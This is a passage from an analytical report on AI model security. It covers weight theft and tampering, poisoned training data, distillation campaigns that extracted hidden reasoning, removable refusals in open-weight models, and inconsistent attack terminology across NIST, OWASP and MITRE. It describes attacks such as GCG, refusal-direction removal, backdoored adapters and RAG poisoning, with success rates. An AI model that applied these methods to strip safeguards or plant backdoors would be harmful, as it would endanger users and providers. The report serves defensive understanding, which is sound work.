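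Companies' admissions deserve more trust than their reassurances, since a company has little reason to invent a weakness. Anthropic's August report admitted, among other weaknesses, that some monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to the blog ai.rud.is (2026). It also admitted that filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). However, the company chooses what to publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) welcomed the report's frankness, but only on the presumption that Anthropic had not left out the worst.

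An actual break-in is better evidence than a rating, though it may be evidence about a narrower question. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. So a few people with a commercial AI model could get into at least part of a leading company's systems, but the weights may lie behind further barriers.

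### Alteration, poisoned data and misuse

RAND's 2024 framework is about theft, copying and imitation. It leaves out several of the attacks that the draft standard includes.

| Threat | RAND's framework | Draft level-five standard |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | included | included |
| Alteration of the weights | left out | included |
| Poisoned training data | left out | included, but detection is unreliable |
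| Malicious prompts | only if they make a system run code | included as hostile outside content |

Some measures against theft also make alteration harder, because a person who cannot open the weight file usually cannot change it. A limit on outgoing data does not prevent alteration, because the attacker does not have to take any data out. An 8-megabyte adapter or fewer than 25 flipped bits can be enough to undo safety training. The company therefore has to check the weights themselves, in memory as well as on disk.

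Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists sabotage and manipulation of its models alongside theft as security problems, and a policy proposal that Anthropic (2026) published in June counts malicious changes to a model's weights as a critical safety incident. Neither document is evidence that the company could detect a skilled attack.

Securing the weights does not protect against poisoned data, because a perfectly guarded file can still contain a backdoor introduced in training. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that developers keep all outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked it, but they concede that the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, none of 11 data defences worked consistently, which suggests that this assessment is accurate.

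Prompts affect weight security only in special cases, such as when hidden text gets an agent on the company's own network to run code that helps someone steal the weights. A picture framer whose email gets an assistant to forward an exhibition schedule gains no access to the weights.

Weight security also does not stop paying customers from misusing a model. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved cyberattacks, state surveillance, influence campaigns, and weapons and biological research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic found no such activity on Fable or Mythos and mentions the stronger safeguards on those models. This is encouraging, but Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

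### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also imitate a model without stealing anything from the provider's computers. In distillation, the rival sends the model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods, but securing the weight file does not prevent it, because the rival needs only the answers, which the provider sells.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. According to The Next Web, it counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A busy honest customer might also reach the average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, so a provider would have to look for patterns across accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek's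 employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

Later in the year, attackers sought models' reasoning as well as their answers. OpenAI hides much of what its models write while working through a problem, partly because this text would help a rival reproduce the models' abilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that began in early July and got models to reveal this hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

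Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. A provider can see what happens on its own service, so its description of the method deserves more confidence than its view of who was responsible. Both companies also compete with the firms they accuse.

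In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described a defence that combines model training, safeguards, detection and account enforcement. In the company's internal tests, the average success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

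That is a very large improvement if it holds against attackers who adapt, but a large campaign could still extract thousands of pieces of reasoning. In 3.4 million attempts, a 54% success rate would yield about 1.8 million pieces, and a 0.2% rate would yield 6,800. Detecting the campaign early could reduce both totals.

#### What the copy inherits

Write x for a prompt, y for the original model's answer and V for the weights of the copy. Training looks for the V that minimises

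−Σ log p(y | x; V)

where the sum runs over the exchanges that the rival collected. The copy learns to answer as the original did on those prompts and on similar ones. It does not receive the original weights, filters or account checks.

Whether the copy learns to refuse depends on what the rival asked the original. If all the exchanges are about programming, nothing in them teaches the copy how to respond to a request for a weapon. Its response will come mostly from its earlier training, which the new training may weaken, as ordinary fine-tuning data did in the tests by Qi and colleagues. A rival who collected refusals could easily delete them. A backdoor in the original probably wouldn't carry over either, because the exchanges are unlikely to contain its trigger. Work on subliminal learning suggests that some preferences might carry over.

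Filters on the original model help a little. If a filter blocks an answer, the rival never receives it, so the copy cannot learn dangerous details from it. These expectations follow from the training method and are not measurements of any particular Chinese model.

It is also unclear how much the copying has helped. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* reports on research into whether reasoning taken from American models improved Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The researchers found signs that it had, but called the results "suggestive but inconclusive".

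### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without stealing them. RAND leaves such models out of its framework because guarding one copy of a public file would not keep the weights from anyone. How much this matters depends on what open models can do. They are now close to the best closed models in some dangerous skills.

*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, August 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software vulnerabilities. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had both come out that summer, scored lower. On a test of developing working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored below only those two among the models Z.ai compared. If Z.ai tested Fable 5 with its hacking filters on, blocked answers would have lowered that model's score, so the results may understate the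 gap in ability. They may still describe fairly well what an ordinary user could get from each model.

The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of a general gap of four to eight months is now about a year old. *'It's a hurricane warning'* (Nickel and Miller, 2026) cites estimates that China would have a model comparable to Claude Mythos in at most six to 12 months. Those estimates compare countries rather than open and closed models, and a Chinese company could keep such a model closed.

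Z.ai at first let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Kurakin and colleagues later tested it as an open-weight model, so the restriction was apparently temporary. Such a delay gives defenders time to repair software, and it is one of the few precautions that a developer can take only before publishing the weights.

Once a model's weights are published, one person can remove its refusals and share the result with everyone else. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, drew on more than 8,000 online repositories of models and tested 20 modified ones, which complied with unsafe requests far more often than unmodified models did. The number of repositories is a poor guide to the number of users, because the same altered model is often counted several times in different compressed formats, and people who alter a model for themselves aren't counted.

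A July 2026 commentary in Lawfare argues that the Chinese authorities will not be comfortable with companies releasing increasingly powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove, and that the US government has its own reasons to want change. It predicts that the frequent release of highly capable open-weight models will end. Any government restriction on releases would apply only to future models.

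## Standards and literature surveys: how the same words name different points

The same attack on a language model can have different names in research papers, security standards and product descriptions. One name can also refer to attacks at different intervention points, which can make a defence seem to cover more than it does.

Iyer and colleagues, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured the first problem. They took 932 papers on attacks, published between early 2023 and early 2026, and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro list every attack each paper mentioned. Merging different names for the same attack reduced 6,366 mentions to 2,521 distinct attacks. (The team later dropped 161 of these because they were out of scope or were not attacks.)

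GCG, a 2023 method that searches for odd-looking text to add to a harmful request, appears under 29 names in 376 of the papers. AutoDAN, another automated method, has 11 names across 259 papers. Anyone who searches for only one name will miss relevant work and may mistake an old attack for a new one.

### What the main benchmarks test

Iyer and colleagues also asked which kinds of attack the three main public benchmarks cover. They sorted attacks into 507 types and placed these in a grid of 24 cells, with rows for what the attacker wants and columns for how the attack gets past a defence. Each cell shows how many attack types it contains, and "tested" means that at least one of the benchmarks covers the cell.

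| Attacker's aim | Conflicting instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images or sound | Instructions in outside content | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78, tested | 108, tested | 125, tested | 53, tested | 0 | 13 |
| Control of the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, tested | 0 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, tested | 13 |
| Disruption of the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

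HarmBench, which uses 18 attack methods, covers the four tested cells in the top row, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents against instructions hidden in outside content. They cover the same two cells as each other, although the paper states that the three benchmarks share no cells. HarmBench shares none with either. Together, the three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 without the partly covered ones. Three further benchmarks add no new cells.

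The six tested cells contain 409 of the 507 attack types, or about 81%, so the benchmarks cover most of what researchers study. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, because a popular research topic is not necessarily a dangerous one. That is reasonable, but counting cells gives a cell with one attack type the same weight as a cell with 125, and neither figure measures what attackers do.

One of the tested cells in the grid records no attacks in the literature that steal private information through instructions in outside content, yet InjecAgent has 544 test cases of this kind. This may be because the sorting rules count any attack that makes a model take an action as control of the system, and stealing data usually requires an action such as sending an email.

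#### Model internals and disruption

None of the six benchmarks tests attacks on model internals, such as steering a model's activations or removing its refusal direction. A model can do much worse against these attacks than against the ones the benchmarks test. On one set of harmful requests, GCG succeeded 69% of the time, while lowering the scores of tokens that begin a refusal succeeded 96% of the time. The second attack acts at decoding, so a good benchmark score is not evidence that a model resists it.

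The finding applies only to the six benchmarks in the audit. *TamperBench*, for example, tests changes to weights and to the vectors that represent input tokens.

The benchmarks also leave out attacks that disrupt a service. One such attack made reasoning models write up to 46 times as many tokens as usual while still answering correctly, which could greatly increase the provider's costs. Another needed only five requests a minute to reduce a service to 1% of its normal capacity. Training a model to refuse harmful requests would not help much against these attacks, because the content of the requests can be harmless.

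#### Limits of the audit

Iyer and colleagues found 414 types of attack on training, including poisoned data and backdoors, but left them out of the grid, so it mainly covers prompt attacks, with a few on activations and decoding. If the grid also covered training data, weights and adapters, the six benchmarks would probably leave an even larger share of it untested.

The number in each cell is approximate because a language model, Gemini, sorted most of the attacks. People who checked 200 of the classifications judged 92% correct, but another model, Claude Opus 4.6, assigned only 80.5% of them to the same cell. The main finding depends less on Gemini's accuracy because the team placed the benchmarks in the grid by hand.

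The collection of papers is also incomplete. It contained only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers cited in another survey, although the attacks in the other 18 appeared in the grid through papers that cited them.

### Where five schemes put a backdoored adapter

Suppose a museum downloads an adapter that makes its chatbot's answers suitable for children. The adapter contains a backdoor that sends visitors to a fake ticket site when their question includes a certain phrase. How a scheme classifies this attack depends on the scheme's purpose.

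Vassilev and colleagues, who wrote the NIST terminology, sort attacks by several properties at once:

- the stage of the model's life cycle, such as training or deployment
- the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt a service, corrupt its behaviour, obtain private information or misuse it
- the attacker's capability, such as control over training data, web pages or the model itself
- the attacker's knowledge of the system

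The adapter attack comes from someone who controls part of the model and wants to corrupt its behaviour. It fits two of their entries, "model poisoning" because of how the museum received the adapter and "backdoor poisoning" because of what the adapter does.

OWASP (2026), a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for language-model applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order, in which supply chain risks come fourth and data and model poisoning fifth. (The supply chain is everything a developer gets from others, such as models, data and software.)

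The adapter could go under supply chain or poisoning. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the supply chain entry includes misplaced trust in downloaded files, and the poisoning entry includes malicious fine-tuning.

The ranking reflects what experts worry about, which does not always match incident data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection ranked first for the third time despite relatively few recorded incidents.

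*ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists the techniques attackers use and the purpose of each. It puts making the adapter under "Poison AI Model", getting it to the museum under "AI Supply Chain Compromise", and the museum's loading it under "Unsafe AI Artifacts". Splitting the attack into steps is more useful to a defender than a single label, because each step offers a different opportunity to interrupt it.

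| Scheme | Sorts attacks by | Place for the backdoored adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Goal, capability, knowledge and life-cycle stage | Model poisoning and backdoor poisoning |
| OWASP | Risk to an application | Supply chain, or data and model poisoning |
| MITRE | Purpose and technique | A separate entry for each step |
| Natanzi and Tang | Stage of the life cycle or application | Packaging and supply chain |
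| Iyer and colleagues | Target and the defence the attack gets past | None |

These labels can suggest different checks. Someone who calls the adapter a supply chain problem might verify who published it, while someone who calls it poisoning might ask to see its training data. Both checks are useful, but a dishonest publisher could pass the identity check and supply clean-looking data, so the museum would still need to look for hidden behaviour in the combined model.

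A crosswalk in OWASP's *Resources Library* links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in other frameworks. This should help people find related entries, but two linked entries may still cover different attacks, so a defence for one may not work for everything in the other.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

The best-known naming dispute is over whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", says it is not. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking.

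Willison defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. Jailbreaking attacks the safety measures built into the model. He named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a website mistakes text typed into a form for part of a database command. Maxime's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes Willison's argument that there is no prompt injection if an application does not mix trusted and untrusted text.

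OWASP's 2025 list, by contrast, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Its entry, reproduced in *OWASP LLM01*, defines prompt injection as manipulating a model's responses through its input, which can include getting past safety measures. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* prefers Willison's distinction between the two but accepts that grouping them has some logic. Both attacks use crafted input to change what a model does, and one category is simpler than two.

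Pillar Security adds that MITRE groups the two attacks in the same way, but this no longer seems accurate. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* is a separate entry with a much broader definition. It includes methods that don't require a prompt, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse less, editing its weights, loading an adapter and removing its filters.

Vassilev and colleagues take a middle position. They use "direct prompting attack" for any attack the main user makes through the prompt, including jailbreaks, and "indirect prompt injection" for instructions in outside content. But they give one entry two names, "Prompt Injection" in the index and "Direct Prompting Attack" in the text.

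Willison's definitions of prompt injection and jailbreaking can overlap. When a visitor types a jailbreak into the museum's chatbot, the attack targets the model's safety training. It also meets his condition for prompt injection, because the software joins the visitor's untrusted text to the museum's own instructions. It therefore helps to ask both who wrote the text and what the attacker is trying to get past.

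Willison's distinction seems more useful than OWASP's grouping for choosing a defence, because refusal training does not address injections that ask for something harmless. The benchmarks also test the two problems separately. HarmBench covers harmful output, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover instructions in outside content, so a good score on one problem is weak evidence about the other.

People can also change their minds about the terms. Schulhoff (2024) writes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he had always considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection until an online discussion that included Willison.

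### Poisoning and backdoors

In most research on language models, "poisoning" means adding harmful examples to training data. Vassilev and colleagues call this "data poisoning" and use "model poisoning" for attacks in which someone supplies a maliciously made model. The distinction is useful because an attacker who edits a model's weights directly may not need poisoned data.

Other schemes divide data poisoning and model poisoning differently. MITRE has an entry for poisoned training data, but its "Poison AI Model" entry covers both training on such data and changing the weights directly. OWASP puts data and models in one category, although the short description in its *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps* begins with data alone.

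Poisoning can also happen without any training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches documents while answering and adds what it finds to the prompt. MITRE calls placing malicious text in those documents "RAG Poisoning". Natanzi and Tang consider the single term "poisoning" insufficient because the target might be training data, retrieved documents, an agent's memory, the descriptions of its tools, or the benchmarks used to test it.

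If a supplier tells a museum that it checks for poisoning, the museum needs to know which data the supplier checks. A scan of the training data would miss a false page about opening hours that someone added to the museum's document collection.

The term "backdoor" has a different problem, because it describes an effect but not how an attacker achieved it. The hidden behaviour can come from training documents, an edit to a few weights, an adapter or a chat template. In July 2026 MITRE added a separate entry for changes to templates and similar files.

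In ordinary computer security, a backdoor is a hidden way into a computer, such as the remote-access code in some model files. A scanner that reports no backdoors may have looked only for such code. MITRE lists malicious code in model files separately from poisoned weights. It rates malicious code as "Realized", its term for techniques attackers have used in real incidents, and poisoned weights only as "Demonstrated".

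### Tampering

Che and colleagues use "tampering" for changes to a model's weights or activations. Iyer and colleagues use it for any attack that gets past a model's safety training. They took the term from STRIDE, an older scheme that lists tampering as one of six kinds of security threat.

Of the 377 attack types that the audit counts as tampering in this broad sense, 364 are outside the model internals column. Che and colleagues would not count most of these as tampering, because the attacker changes only the input. A company could therefore truthfully report that its model resisted hundreds of tampering attacks in the broad sense without testing any change to the weights.

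Even in its narrower sense, a term can overstate what a defence covers. TAR is short for "Tampering Attack Resistance", but in one test, removing the refusal direction from a model defended with TAR still made it comply with most harmful requests.

### "Robust", "guardrail" and "open source"

A "robust" system keeps working when something goes wrong, but writers differ on what that something is. Vassilev and colleagues use the word for systems that withstand attacks on security and privacy, and exclude accidental failures from their terminology. Elsewhere in machine learning, it can mean that a model still works on misspelled text or blurred photographs. Iyer and colleagues also use "robustness" for whether their results stay the same when another model sorts the attacks.

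A chatbot that can answer badly spelled questions about opening hours is robust in one of these senses, but that isn't evidence that it can resist someone who looks for its weaknesses.

"Guardrail" can mean a filter around a model or behaviour trained into it, and MITRE uses the word in both senses. One entry describes fine-tuning a model to remove its guardrails, which makes sense only if they are in the weights. Another describes disguising text to get past guardrails that identify malicious content, and these seem to be filters.

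The difference matters most when someone downloads a model, because a separate filter does not come with the file. A museum that chooses a model for the guardrails on the developer's website could therefore install it without them.

People often say "open source" when they mean "open-weight". MITRE uses "open source" for models whose weights an attacker can fully access, while Vassilev and colleagues refer to "open weights". In software, open source means people can read and change the source code. Someone who hears an open-weight model called open source might wrongly assume that others have already searched its training data for poison, but developers usually don't release that data.

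### How much harm the confusion causes

The untested cells in the audit by Iyer and colleagues are real gaps, but confusing names may not have caused them. HarmBench's developers could have known what a jailbreak is and still chosen not to test attacks on activations. Iyer and colleagues suggest that designers are drawn to the most visible kinds of attack. Some gaps also have a practical cause, since a test that only sends prompts to a model cannot alter its internals.

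There is more direct evidence that inconsistent names waste work. The team had to write special rules to merge more than 50 groups of attack names, and it corrected 33 claims that an attack was new. Inconsistent names make research harder to compare, but this evidence does not show that they made anyone's system less secure.

Security companies make stronger claims. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* blames several breaches in 2025 on organisations defending against both attacks in the same way, and points to weaknesses in the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Those weaknesses show that the tools' defences failed, but blaming the terminology would also require evidence that the people responsible chose the wrong defence because they misunderstood the attack.

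Pillar Security points out that some product pages advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying whether it covers jailbreaks, instructions in outside content, or both. A customer could easily buy the wrong product as a result, though vague advertising does not prove that anyone has.

### Questions to ask about each term

| Term | What it can mean | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Instructions in outside content, or any input that manipulates a model | Who wrote the text in the test, the user or someone else? |
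| Jailbreak | A prompt that gets past safety training, or any method of removing safeguards | Could the attacker change only the prompt, or also the weights and filters? |
| Poisoning | Harmful training data, a maliciously altered model, or false text in retrieved documents | What exactly did the supplier check? |
| Backdoor | Hidden behaviour that needs a trigger, or code that gives access to a computer | Did the check cover the model's behaviour as well as its files, including adapters and templates? |
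| Tampering | Changes to weights or activations, or any attack on safety training | Which changes did the testers make, and how hard did they try? |
| Robust | Able to withstand attacks, able to cope with accidental errors, or (of a research result) stable | Against what, and did the attacker know about the defence? |
| Guardrail | A separate filter, or behaviour trained into the weights | Does it still work if someone runs a copy of the model? |
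| Open source | Public weights, or public code and possibly training data as well | Which parts can outsiders download and inspect? |
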